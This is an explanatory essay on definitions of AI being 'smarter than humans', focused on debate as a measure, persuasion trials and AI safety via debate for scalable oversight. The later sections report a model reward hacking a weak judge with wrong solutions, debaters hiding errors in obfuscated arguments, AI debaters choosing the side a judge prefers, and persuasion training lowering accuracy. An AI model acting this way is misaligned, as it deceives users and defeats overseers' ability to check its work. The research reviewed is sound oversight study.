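# What "smarter than humans" means: winning debates, solving new problems and learning quickly as definitions of AI capability

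## What a claim that AI is smarter than humans has to specify

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do work that takes people thought, such as playing chess, translating or proving theorems. Researchers have compared these machines with people from the start. In 1950 the computing pioneer Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with an unseen person and an unseen machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell which is which. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* recounts that OpenAI's model GPT-4.5 passed decisively in 2025 and that the result barely made the news. The article also cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who has argued that people redefine "real intelligence" whenever a machine meets the existing definition.

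The argument has since moved to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human breadth of ability. In September 2026 OpenAI said that AGI might have arrived, or be imminent, with its new model Astra. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser asked several researchers about this. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates AGI to the first large language models, the systems behind chatbots. These models learn by predicting the next word of a text, and turned out to do many things nobody had trained them for directly. Ben Goertzel, an early champion of the term, had been using Astra and found that it only sped up work Goertzel could already do alone. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness reserves the term for a system that has read far less than a person and still learns and reasons better. These three are applying different tests, and may not disagree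 about what current systems can do.

### The four blanks

"This machine is smarter than humans" is neither true nor false until the speaker specifies four things: which ability, which humans, what range of tasks, and what resources. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, makes nearly the same point about the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks", which leaves open which humans, which tasks, and what access and effort each side gets.

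The choice of ability matters because people use "smart" for several things, including knowing a great deal, arguing well and learning quickly, and a system can do one well without doing the others well. The choice of which humans to compare it with matters at least as much. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* argues that people differ so widely at any kind of cognitive work that no single "human level" exists. Most adults cannot read a chest X-ray at all, so a system that reads X-rays badly may already beat the median adult and still be useless to a hospital.

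The range of skills a claim covers and the resources it allows are easier to overlook. *Human-Level AI* (2014), by the research project AI Impacts, gives the example of a machine that cannot fully compete for work as a waiter because a few customers prefer human waiters. If "human-level" required every economically useful skill, that preference alone would disqualify the machine, which is a stricter standard than most people have in mind. The same page asks whether a system that reproduces a person's behaviour for ten billion dollars a year is "human-level". *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, also by AI Impacts, points out that a machine matching a person at any price could plausibly appear years before one that does so at a person's price, though people often imagine the two events coinciding. A claim also has to specify time limits, tools, speed and the number of copies running at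 once.

A claim about the same AI system can be true under one definition and false under another. Aguilera Briones took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and tested it against several competing types of definition using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under definitions based on levels of performance and breadth, on psychological test batteries and on learning efficiency, and was undecided under definitions based on replacing workers. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so someone else might reach different verdicts in some cases, but the verdicts would probably still vary because the definitions measure different things.

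### Three classic wordings

The statistician I. J. Good gave the oldest well-known definition in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted by Chalmers in *The Singularity*).

The physicist Mark Gubrud introduced the term AGI in a 1997 conference paper on arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud meant systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can replace a person in nearly any phase of industrial or military work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence, in the 2014 book of that name, as a mind whose cognitive performance "greatly exceeds" that of humans in "virtually all domains of interest".

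| | Which ability | Which humans | What range | What resources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good, 1965 | Intellectual activities | The cleverest person | All of them | Unstated |
| Gubrud, 1997 | Acquiring and reasoning with general knowledge | Whoever would otherwise do the job | Nearly all industrial and military operations | Brain-like complexity and speed, no price |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Cognitive performance | "Humans", not further specified | Virtually all domains of interest | Unstated |

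Good's definition sets the highest bar. The machine must outdo the best mathematician at mathematics and the best strategist at strategy, which no human does. Good wanted the definition to cover every intellectual activity because designing machines is one of them. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines, and these could design better ones again, in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". But that inference relies only on the ability to design machines, so a machine that far surpassed people at that alone could start the process while falling well short of Good's definition.

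Gubrud's standard is lower, since a system only has to rival the brain. Gubrud explicitly does not require it to be conscious or to work the way the brain does. The test is whether the system can replace people in running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle, because an arms industry without people could expand without human delays and reluctance.

Bostrom's definition covers a similar range of abilities to Good's but doesn't specify which humans to compare the machine with. Another of his definitions does, comparing the machine with "the best current human minds across many very general cognitive domains". Wilks (2019), in a lecture critical of Bostrom, notes that Bostrom concedes this version is vague. It also requires less breadth, since a system could excel in many general domains and fail in several others. Neither Good's "far" nor Bostrom's "greatly" is quantified.

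### Level and generality

Two of the blanks, the human comparison and the range of tasks, correspond to level and generality, which people treat as one thing in everyday talk. Level is how well a system does a task, and generality is how many kinds of task it can do. Musser contrasts a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general.

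Computer chess shows that a system's level of ability can rise without the system becoming more general. According to *relative ability*, a LessWrong page on grades of machine performance, chess programs in 1986 were clearly weaker than a human master but could produce surprising moves. In 1991 a program on a home computer was an even match for a strong amateur. Just before 1996 programs played as well as exceptional humans, and by 2006 they always won, but they were no better than earlier programs at anything except chess.

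In *Superintelligent*, Yudkowsky proposes a similar scale for a single domain: subhuman, par-human, weakly superhuman (better than all humans most of the time), strongly superhuman (better than all humans by a significant margin) and optimal (impossible to improve on). The optimal level reveals a small flaw in Good's wording, because perfect play at noughts and crosses leads to a draw, so no machine can far surpass a careful child at it. Yudkowsky therefore counts a system as superintelligent if, in every cognitive domain, it is either strongly superhuman or optimal.

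A widely used scheme from Google DeepMind, which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues published in 2023, places AI systems on a grid of performance and generality. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) explains that in this scheme performance means how a system compares with humans on a given task, and generality means the range of tasks on which it reaches a target level. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives the upper levels as percentiles of skilled adults: the 50th for "Competent", the 90th for "Expert", the 99th for "Virtuoso", and better than everyone for "Superhuman". AlphaGo, the program that defeated the world's best players of the board game Go, counts as a virtuoso but narrow system.

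On these definitions, the two dimensions are distinct but not fully independent. A higher target level shrinks the range of tasks on which a system meets it, so the same system may be general by the standard of a median adult but narrow by the standard of an expert. The scheme also allows only two values of breadth, "narrow" and "general". *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to this and propose five degrees instead.

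AI Impacts points out that if "human-level" means matching people at every skill, the first system to qualify will be much better than people at many of them. Machines are already far better than people at arithmetic, for example, and will presumably remain so. Most observers would call a system that is "human-level" in this strict sense superhuman.

### From an idea to a score

Once a claim is fully specified, testing whether it is true requires some terms from the study of measurement. A capability is what a system can do under stated conditions, whether or not it does so in ordinary use. Researchers can't observe a capability directly, so they infer it from the system's answers, moves and finished tasks.

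Operationalisation means turning an idea such as "good at mathematics" into a procedure that yields a result. The most common such procedure is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare systems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks a well-known benchmark, GSM8K, into the quality of interest (multi-step mathematical reasoning), the task (answering word problems from grade-school mathematics) and the scoring rule (an exact match with the right answer). A benchmark's makers choose each step from the quality to the score, and a critic can accept the score but reject what they infer from it.

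Construct validity is how well a test measures the quality it is named after. For example, examiners who write a mathematics paper for candidates without calculators pick numbers that are easy to handle, so a high score is weak evidence of skill at arithmetic with awkward numbers. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. About 78% of the benchmark papers defined the quality they set out to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. About 53% offered evidence of construct validity, and only about a third compared the models with a human baseline, which is the score of a group of people who took the same test.

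Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that on many benchmarks "superhuman" means only that a model's accuracy exceeded the average human's on those questions. The questions may have been in the model's training data. Rewording a mathematics problem, or changing the names in it, has sometimes shifted scores drastically, which should not happen if the score reflects mathematical ability. Kearns says the people who rely on such results care about whether the system can do mathematics, and hardly at all about its score on one particular test.

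A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which some conclusion, duty or safeguard is meant to apply. Anyone who sets one assumes that the measured quantity will keep tracking what they care about. That assumption can fail, as it did with an older threshold for computer hardware. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers" and set the threshold at 195 million theoretical operations per second. LawAI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* recounts that ordinary computers improved so fast that officials had to revise the figure six times within a decade.

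### Knowledge, reasoning and learning

Psychologists met a version of this dispute long before AI researchers did. A person can do well on a test by already knowing the answers or by working them out on the spot. Raymond Cattell called the first ability crystallised intelligence, meaning accumulated knowledge and practised skill, and the second fluid intelligence, meaning the ability to reason about unfamiliar material. Brown (2016), in *Hebb and Cattell*, examined the correspondence of the early 1940s and concluded that Cattell had adopted and renamed Donald Hebb's "intelligence A" and "intelligence B", although Cattell usually gets the credit for the distinction.

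When testing people of similar schooling, a tester can often ignore the distinction between knowledge and reasoning ability, because everyone has had roughly the same chance to learn the material and those who reason well tend to have learned more of it. That assumption is much less safe for a system trained on a large part of the internet. The computer scientist François Chollet argued in 2019 that benchmarks measure skill, and that developers can increase skill with enough training data without producing any general ability to reason. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) presents his argument alongside the psychologists' older work.

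In 1921 the psychologist Herbert Woodrow defined intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity". This is close to fluid intelligence but not identical. Someone might reason well through an unfamiliar problem on Monday and be no quicker with a similar one on Tuesday. By Woodrow's standard that person lacks an important part of intelligence, even if every answer was correct.

### Three definitions and three machines

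Three definitions recur when people say that AI is, or will be, smarter than humans.

- **Debate performance:** the smarter party is the one that more often wins arguments or changes minds, as a judge or an audience decides.
- **Novel problem-solving:** the smarter party is the one that finds correct answers to more, or harder, problems whose solutions were not available to it.
- **Skill-acquisition efficiency:** the smarter party is the one that gains more new skill from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience.

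Other definitions include broad checklists of abilities and tests of whether a machine can do paid jobs. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compares six definitions, with problem-solving and learning efficiency as separate entries, and borrows a method from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Carnap held that when a scholar replaces a loose everyday concept with an exact one, it makes more sense to ask how well the replacement serves its purpose than whether it is right or wrong. He applied this to probability, where scholars had been attacking one another's definitions. He found that some meant how strongly evidence supports a statement, others meant how often an event happens in the long run, and no broader concept covered both. "Smarter" may also refer to separate concepts that no broader one covers.

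In an invented example, three machines each face 100 debates against human champions, 50 unsolved problems, and one level of an unfamiliar game, where fewer moves are better. For comparison, a human champion wins half of their debates against other champions, a team of specialists solves 4 of the problems in a year, and the median first-time player needs 200 moves to finish the level.

| | Debates won (of 100) | Problems solved (of 50) | Moves to finish the level |
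| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine A | 80 | 3 | 900 |
| Machine B | 45 | 21 | 600 |
| Machine C | 55 | 5 | 140 |
| Human comparison | 50 | 4 | 200 |

Machine A is the smartest by debate performance, B by solving new problems and C by how efficiently it learns new skills. This ranking doesn't show whether each machine is smarter than humans. A beats the human figure only in debate, and B only on the unsolved problems. C beats it on all three measures, even though it is a long way behind A in debate and behind B in problem-solving.

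The details still unspecified can overturn even these results. If the best human player finishes the level in 120 moves, C is no longer ahead of humans on that level. If A's debates all concerned public policy and A wins only 35 in 100 on technical questions, its lead over people depends on the range of topics. If B had a month of computing for each problem and solves only 2 with an hour for each, its lead depends on the resources.

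Averaging the columns does not avoid the choice, because the winner depends on the method of averaging. If the machines are ranked from first to third on each test and the ranks are averaged, C comes first (1.67), followed by B (2.0) and A (2.33). If each score is divided by the human figure (or the human figure by the score for moves, where fewer is better) and those ratios are averaged, B comes first (2.16), followed by C (1.26) and A (0.86). The methods disagree because B solved five times as many problems as the specialists did, which counts in full in the average of ratios but only as a first place in the average of ranks.

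## Winning debates as the measure

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) calls Turing's test the "imitation game". The test is a conversation, so the judge can bring up almost any human pursuit. Turing's sample questions ask for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. The paper also answers critics who thought a machine might produce the right words without understanding them. Examiners have the same doubt about students who may have learned their answers by heart, and they settle it by asking follow-up questions in an oral examination.

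Debate keeps the open-ended conversation of Turing's imitation game and adds an opponent. In the imitation game, a machine only has to pass for a person, and Turing expected it to make deliberate arithmetic mistakes to avoid detection. That test can show that a machine matches people but not that it surpasses them, whereas a debate can show either because it has a winner.

Debate has other attractions as a measure of general ability. The motion can be about anything, so a debater needs wide knowledge. It also has to compose its case quickly and predict what the opponent will say and what the judge will accept. Debate covers questions that have no answer key, such as whether a government should subsidise preschools. A benchmark stops separating systems once they all get nearly everything right, but debate has no maximum score, so a better debater can still beat the current champion.

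In elections, courtrooms and job interviews, people already judge one another by how well they argue. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that many of a society's decisions go to whichever side persuades the people who decide. Skill at persuasion would therefore matter even if it revealed nothing else about the persuader.

### How to score a debate

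One way to judge a debate is to poll the audience before and after it. In many Oxford-style debates, the side that gains more support wins, even if most of the audience still disagrees with it. Persuasion trials refine this method. Each participant rates their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, and the researchers subtract the change in a control group that talked about something else. The result depends partly on where people start, because those who already agree can't move much further. In Hackenburg and colleagues' trials, AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who began fairly opposed and 3.7 points among those who began fairly favourable.

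A panel of judges can instead name a winner, but judges disagree and respond to things that have nothing to do with the arguments. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) used juries of AI models to decide debates between other models, and only 38.3% of the verdicts were unanimous. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) reports a significant advantage for whichever AI debater speaks second. Organisers can cancel out that advantage by running each debate twice with the order swapped, but they can't do much about split juries.

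When many debaters meet in different pairings, a rating system can put them all on one scale. The usual system is Elo, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, then A's expected score, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0, is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Suppose A has a rating of 1,600 and B has 1,500. The exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and 10 to that power is about 0.56. A's expected score is therefore 1/1.56, or 0.64, which means A should win about 64 debates in 100. After each match, A's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K is a constant that sets how fast ratings move. If K is 20, A gains 7.2 points for a win and loses 12.8 for a defeat, because losing to a weaker player is more surprising. The formula can also convert a win rate into a rating gap. Machine A in the invented example above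 won 80 of its 100 debates with human champions, which would put it about 241 points above them.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, applied this formula to AI debaters. They held a tournament of 20 debaters, built from four language models with various methods of improving a draft, and calculated the ratings that best fitted all the results. The ratings changed when they changed the judge, and more capable judges separated good debaters from bad ones more sharply. A debater's Elo rating therefore depends partly on the judge, unlike a chess player's, since the rules of chess decide who has won.

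### AI against expert persuaders

The fullest evidence on how AI compares with skilled humans at persuasion comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, who ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations aimed at persuading 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated one of ten British policy positions, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI, without being told which, and then rated it again. The AI persuaders were leading models from several companies, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to persuade by supplying information.

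The researchers took several steps to give the humans a fair chance. They picked one group through a four-round tournament that began with 1,154 people. Everyone in another group had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international debating competition, and four were world champions. The debaters voted on which positions everyone would argue for. The best performers in the skilled groups won prizes of up to £1,000.

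| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random crowd workers | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Issues seven days ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |

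The best single human estimate was also below the AI average in the first two experiments, at 9.9 points against 13.9.

Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to close the gap by giving 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. It showed them how well each of their past conversations had worked and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterward, the debaters wrote longer messages with about 50% more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which is within the margin of error. They trailed the AI in the same experiment by 4.1 points, compared with 6.0 before coaching.

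Holding the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed worked much better. It had been sending replies of 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Under these limits, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with a margin of error of under two points either way). The likely reason is that the AI gave less information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the limits and about 12 with them, and across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved. This evidence is good but circumstantial, because there were so few groups and no experiment varied the number of claims alone.

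So the AI was more persuasive than a world-class debater if its speed counts, and about as persuasive if it doesn't. Quick composition was one reason for choosing debate as the measure, so someone who adopts this definition can reasonably count speed. But speed is also one of the resources that a claim of "smarter than humans" has to specify.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by having the AI and 18 canvassers from a fundraising firm each ask people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity in earlier years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

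Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

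A contest with two opposing speakers gave a closer result, though with an older model. *This House Debates AI* (2026) matched Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, against 20 experienced debaters in 100 Oxford-style debates of six turns. Five independent raters judged each debate. The model won 51.2% of them, equivalent to an Elo lead of about eight points, and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters by average score. Raters generally put it ahead of the humans on clarity, confidence and formality, but only level with them on most matters of substance, including evidence and originality. The raters' own opinions tended to move towards the side they picked as the winner, so their verdicts agreed fairly well with the polls taken before and after the debates.

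All of these people had agreed to take part and pay attention. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the results have not carried over to the outside world, because an AI that can win an argument still can't make anyone listen to it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also thinks influence may be harder outside the laboratory. Simon separates persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Counting how many people changed their minds doesn't distinguish between the two.

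### How the machines caught up

In February 2019, seven years before these trials, IBM's Project Debater lost a debate to the champion debater Harish Natarajan in San Francisco. The system searched some 400 million newspaper articles for material and assembled it into speeches. It argued that governments should subsidise preschools, and Natarajan argued against. Each side had 15 minutes to prepare and then gave an opening, a rebuttal and a summary. Audience support for subsidies fell from 79% before the debate to 62% afterwards, and opposition rose from 13% to 30%, so Natarajan won clearly.

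The same audience, however, was more likely to say that Project Debater had enriched their knowledge of the subject than that Natarajan had. Natarajan also had an advantage from the start, because most of the audience did not yet agree with him. Even so, few people at the time thought the machine had argued as well as he had. Hackenburg and colleagues cite the IBM team's paper on the system, *An autonomous debating system* (Nature, 2021), as showing that early systems could not match professional debaters' rhetoric.

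Large language models changed this within a few years. In a trial by Francesco Salvi and others (2025), people debated online against either another person or GPT-4. Some debaters, human and AI, received their opponent's age, sex, ethnicity, employment and politics, according to Reason's *AI Chatbots Might Already Be Better Than Humans at Debating*. eWeek's headline, *'Fascinating and Terrifying': AI Wins 64% of Online Arguments Compared to Humans*, omits that the 64% is for GPT-4 with those personal details and excludes debates in which neither side was more persuasive. Without the details, GPT-4 had no clear advantage over people.

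Also in 2025, Philipp Schoenegger and others used a live quiz to compare Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human persuaders who were paid for success. Each persuader tried to talk a quiz-taker into a particular answer, which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Claude was more persuasive in both cases. Quiz-takers scored higher than they would have alone when it argued for right answers, and lower when it argued for wrong ones.

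*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg and others, 2025) reports a later and much larger trial, which tested 19 models on about 77,000 people and 707 political issues. The researchers also checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasive effect by up to half, and well-chosen instructions increased it by up to about a quarter. Both helped more than giving the model personal information about the listener. But where these methods made the models more persuasive, they also made them systematically less accurate.

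Hackenburg and colleagues report that in the 2026 trials, some of the models made more accurate claims than the human persuaders, while others made far less accurate ones.

### Convincing a judge without being right

A debater wins by persuading a judge, so a win is first of all evidence of the ability to persuade that judge. In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, De Wynter and Yuan (2026) ask whether an agent that can keep up a convincing dialogue has to show that it knows what it is talking about. If it doesn't, debate performance has poor construct validity as a measure of intelligence. It would measure persuasiveness, which is important but isn't what most people mean by "smarter".

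Several results support the objection. In Hackenburg and colleagues' trials, the total number of claims a persuader made predicted its persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners seemed largely unable to tell false claims from true ones. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with the listener's impression that the partner had lied or made things up, and false claims were as strongly associated as true ones with the listener's feeling of having learned a lot.

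Those listeners had no opponent to warn them, but the judges in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) did. The researchers wrote AI debates about detective stories with known culprits, in which one side accused the guilty person and the other accused an innocent one. In some versions they rewrote one side's speeches in a style meant to exploit common biases in human judgement, while the evidence in the story stayed the same. Across 369 judges, verdicts moved about nine points towards the side with the slanted rhetoric, whether or not that side was right, so the presence of an opponent did not cancel the effect. The researchers had used only rewrites that swayed at least one AI judge in an earlier test.

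AI debaters may also argue for whatever the judge wants to hear. In the experiments behind *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment*, the models learned something about the judge's character before choosing a side, and they tended to choose the side that suited the judge over the one that matched their own prior beliefs. The experiments also suggest that how persuasive an argument is can differ from how good it is judged to be. The models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed, but in direct comparisons their arguments for the opposite view scored higher on quality, especially clarity and relevance.

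### Debate as a game in which lying loses

A well-known reply to this objection predates modern chatbots. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a simple game as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AI agents receive a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which agent said the most useful true things. The game is zero-sum, meaning one agent's gain is the other's loss.

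The method depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A lone persuader can get away with a falsehood the listener can't detect, but a debater faces an equally capable rival who wins by exposing it. If the claim is true, both agents do best by being honest, and the judge can reach correct verdicts on questions far beyond the judge's own ability.

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate between AI agents with a choice of holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Each agent picks the point most likely to defeat the other's proposal, so the dispute narrows until it reaches something the judge can check without knowing everything about both places.

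They support the claim with a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources needed to solve them. A problem is in the class P if an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. It is in NP if an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Let q be the question and H a judge that runs in polynomial time. With a single agent, the judge can settle questions of the form "is there a statement x for which H(q, x) returns yes?", which are the questions in NP. An opponent adds a second layer, because there must now be an x for which H(q, x, y) returns yes for every reply y. Each further turn adds another layer. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a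 computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and they include perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves. Computer scientists widely believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP.

Counting prime numbers shows how an opponent helps the judge. There are 172 primes between 1 and 1,024. Suppose Alice claims there are 173 and must also say how many lie in each half of the range. Her two figures have to add up to 173, so at least one is false. Bob knows the true counts and points to a false one. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and Bob again picks a part with a false count. After ten halvings, they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. So a judge who couldn't count the primes can still catch the lie by adding a few numbers and testing one. For a range of 2^100 numbers, which no computer could check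 one by one, the same procedure takes 100 halvings.

The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. The judge is an algorithm suited to the problem, and it never gets tired, biased or confused. The problem has a definite answer, and a dispute about it breaks down into steps that the judge can check. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and list reasons why it might fail for people. Judges may believe what they want to hear, and many real questions depend on weighing a lot of weak evidence, whereas a debate follows a single line of argument. The game also differs from the contests described above, because its players choose their own answers and one exposed falsehood is enough to lose. In a competitive debate the organisers assign the sides, so a skilled speaker may have to defend a false one.

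Later theory has relaxed some of the assumptions. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) presents versions of the game in which the honest side can win with limited computation. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) examines how much of the transcript a judge has to read and concludes that even complex tasks may need very little human judgement. OpenAI ran into a harder difficulty when it had people debate physics problems. A dishonest debater could hide an error in a long argument, and the honest debater couldn't find it despite being sure that the conclusion was wrong. These "obfuscated arguments" make a lie easier to tell than to refute, which reverses the central claim. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) treats them as something to watch for once debates move to harder questions.

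### Judges who do not know the answer

Researchers can test the reply directly. They take questions with known answers, hide those answers from the judge, and have two AI debaters argue for different answers. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer that may be right or wrong and the judge can ask it questions.

Khan and colleagues used reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judges couldn't. Human judges chose the correct answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 78% after hearing a single adviser and 60% with no help.

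The researchers then made the AIs more persuasive by generating many drafts and keeping the ones that a model playing the judge preferred. In debates, judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, because the added skill helped the side with the right answer more than the side with the wrong one. When a single adviser argued with no opponent, judges became less accurate as the adviser became more persuasive.

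Khan and colleagues' debaters could quote the story, and a tool marked each quotation as genuine or not. Without such a tool, they point out, the dishonest side could invent a different story. The judge's only disadvantage was not having read the story. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, with weaker AI models as judges. On every task, debate still beat a single adviser assigned a random side to argue. But when the debaters had no text that was hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

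Real judges also have opinions before a debate begins. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people with strong views about Covid-19 and found that debate was more effective than a single adviser at moving them towards accurate beliefs. Human judges reached 70.1% accuracy with debate, and AI judges acting as people with similar backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote questions on ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and neither had a hidden text.

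| Judges | Correct without help | Correct after a debate | Correct after a single adviser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People, hidden story (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 88% | 78% |
| AI models, hidden story (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 76% | 54% |
| People, unfamiliar science (Carro and colleagues) | 41% | 58% | 49% |
| GPT-5.2, same questions | 85% | 90% | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4, same questions | 85% | 79% | 77% |

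In Carro and colleagues' experiment, a separate group of people heard the single adviser. Their accuracy started at 51% and fell slightly after they heard the advice. Debate helped human judges, but they were still wrong about four times in ten. Pooling their votes, with more weight for the more confident ones, raised accuracy to 65%. The effect on AI judges varied by model, and most of the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. GPT-5.2's gain was statistically significant, but Claude Sonnet 4's loss after a debate was not.

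*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for the mixed results. In its version of debate, one AI proposes a solution to a programming problem or visual puzzle, a second criticises it, and a weaker AI decides whether the solution is right. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of debater and judge, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. It made no difference in the other two.

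In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims itself. In the two failures, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the critic's claims instead of checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense, because a critic adds nothing if it can't spot the error or if the judge never checks its objections. Rebuttals made no measurable difference, so nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement.

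The hardest test is to train AI systems on the judge's verdicts, because training then rewards any answer the judge accepts, right or wrong. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. When the model argued alone, it soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. When a critic took part, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the model's peak accuracy was slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%.

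The critic needed a word limit because the judge favoured longer critiques. In early runs without a limit, its critiques kept getting longer and it won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably teach debaters to exploit the judge unless designers impose restrictions like this one.

The debates run by Khan and colleagues and by Carro and colleagues also had word limits, which means that much of the evidence that debate favours the truth comes from debates in which nobody could win by saying more. AI appears to have out-persuaded the champion debaters by saying more. The persuasion trials also had a single persuader and no opponent, which makes them closer to the adviser set-up, where more persuasive AIs made Khan and colleagues' judges less accurate.

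### What a win shows about the winner

Elo ratings can be used to estimate how much being right helps a debater. Two copies of the same model are equally skilled, so if the judge tends to pick the correct side when they debate, that side's advantage must come from being right. The AI judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment chose correctly 76% of the time, which corresponds to an advantage of about 200 points. The human judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment chose correctly 58% of the time, which corresponds to a little over 50 points.

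If one debater is rated 300 points above the other but has to defend the false answer, the truth reduces that lead. When the truth is worth 200 points to the opponent, the better debater still has a net lead of 100 and wins 64% of the time. When it is worth 50, the better debater wins about 81% of the time. This calculation is rough because it treats the value of the truth as fixed, whereas Khan and colleagues found that it grew with the debaters' skill. But it shows why debate is a reasonable way to find the truth only when the debaters are equally good. If an AI is much better at arguing than its human opponent, its victory is weak evidence that it was right.

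A long run of wins is informative if the debater argues both sides of each question, because easy positions then can't explain its record. It shows that the debater can produce relevant, coherent arguments on many subjects, and do so faster or better than its opponents in the judges' opinion. Showing that it knows more or reasons better takes further evidence. Its claims should survive fact-checking, and it should win more often when it argues the correct side. Its lead should also persist when both sides have the same number of words and the judge can check their sources.

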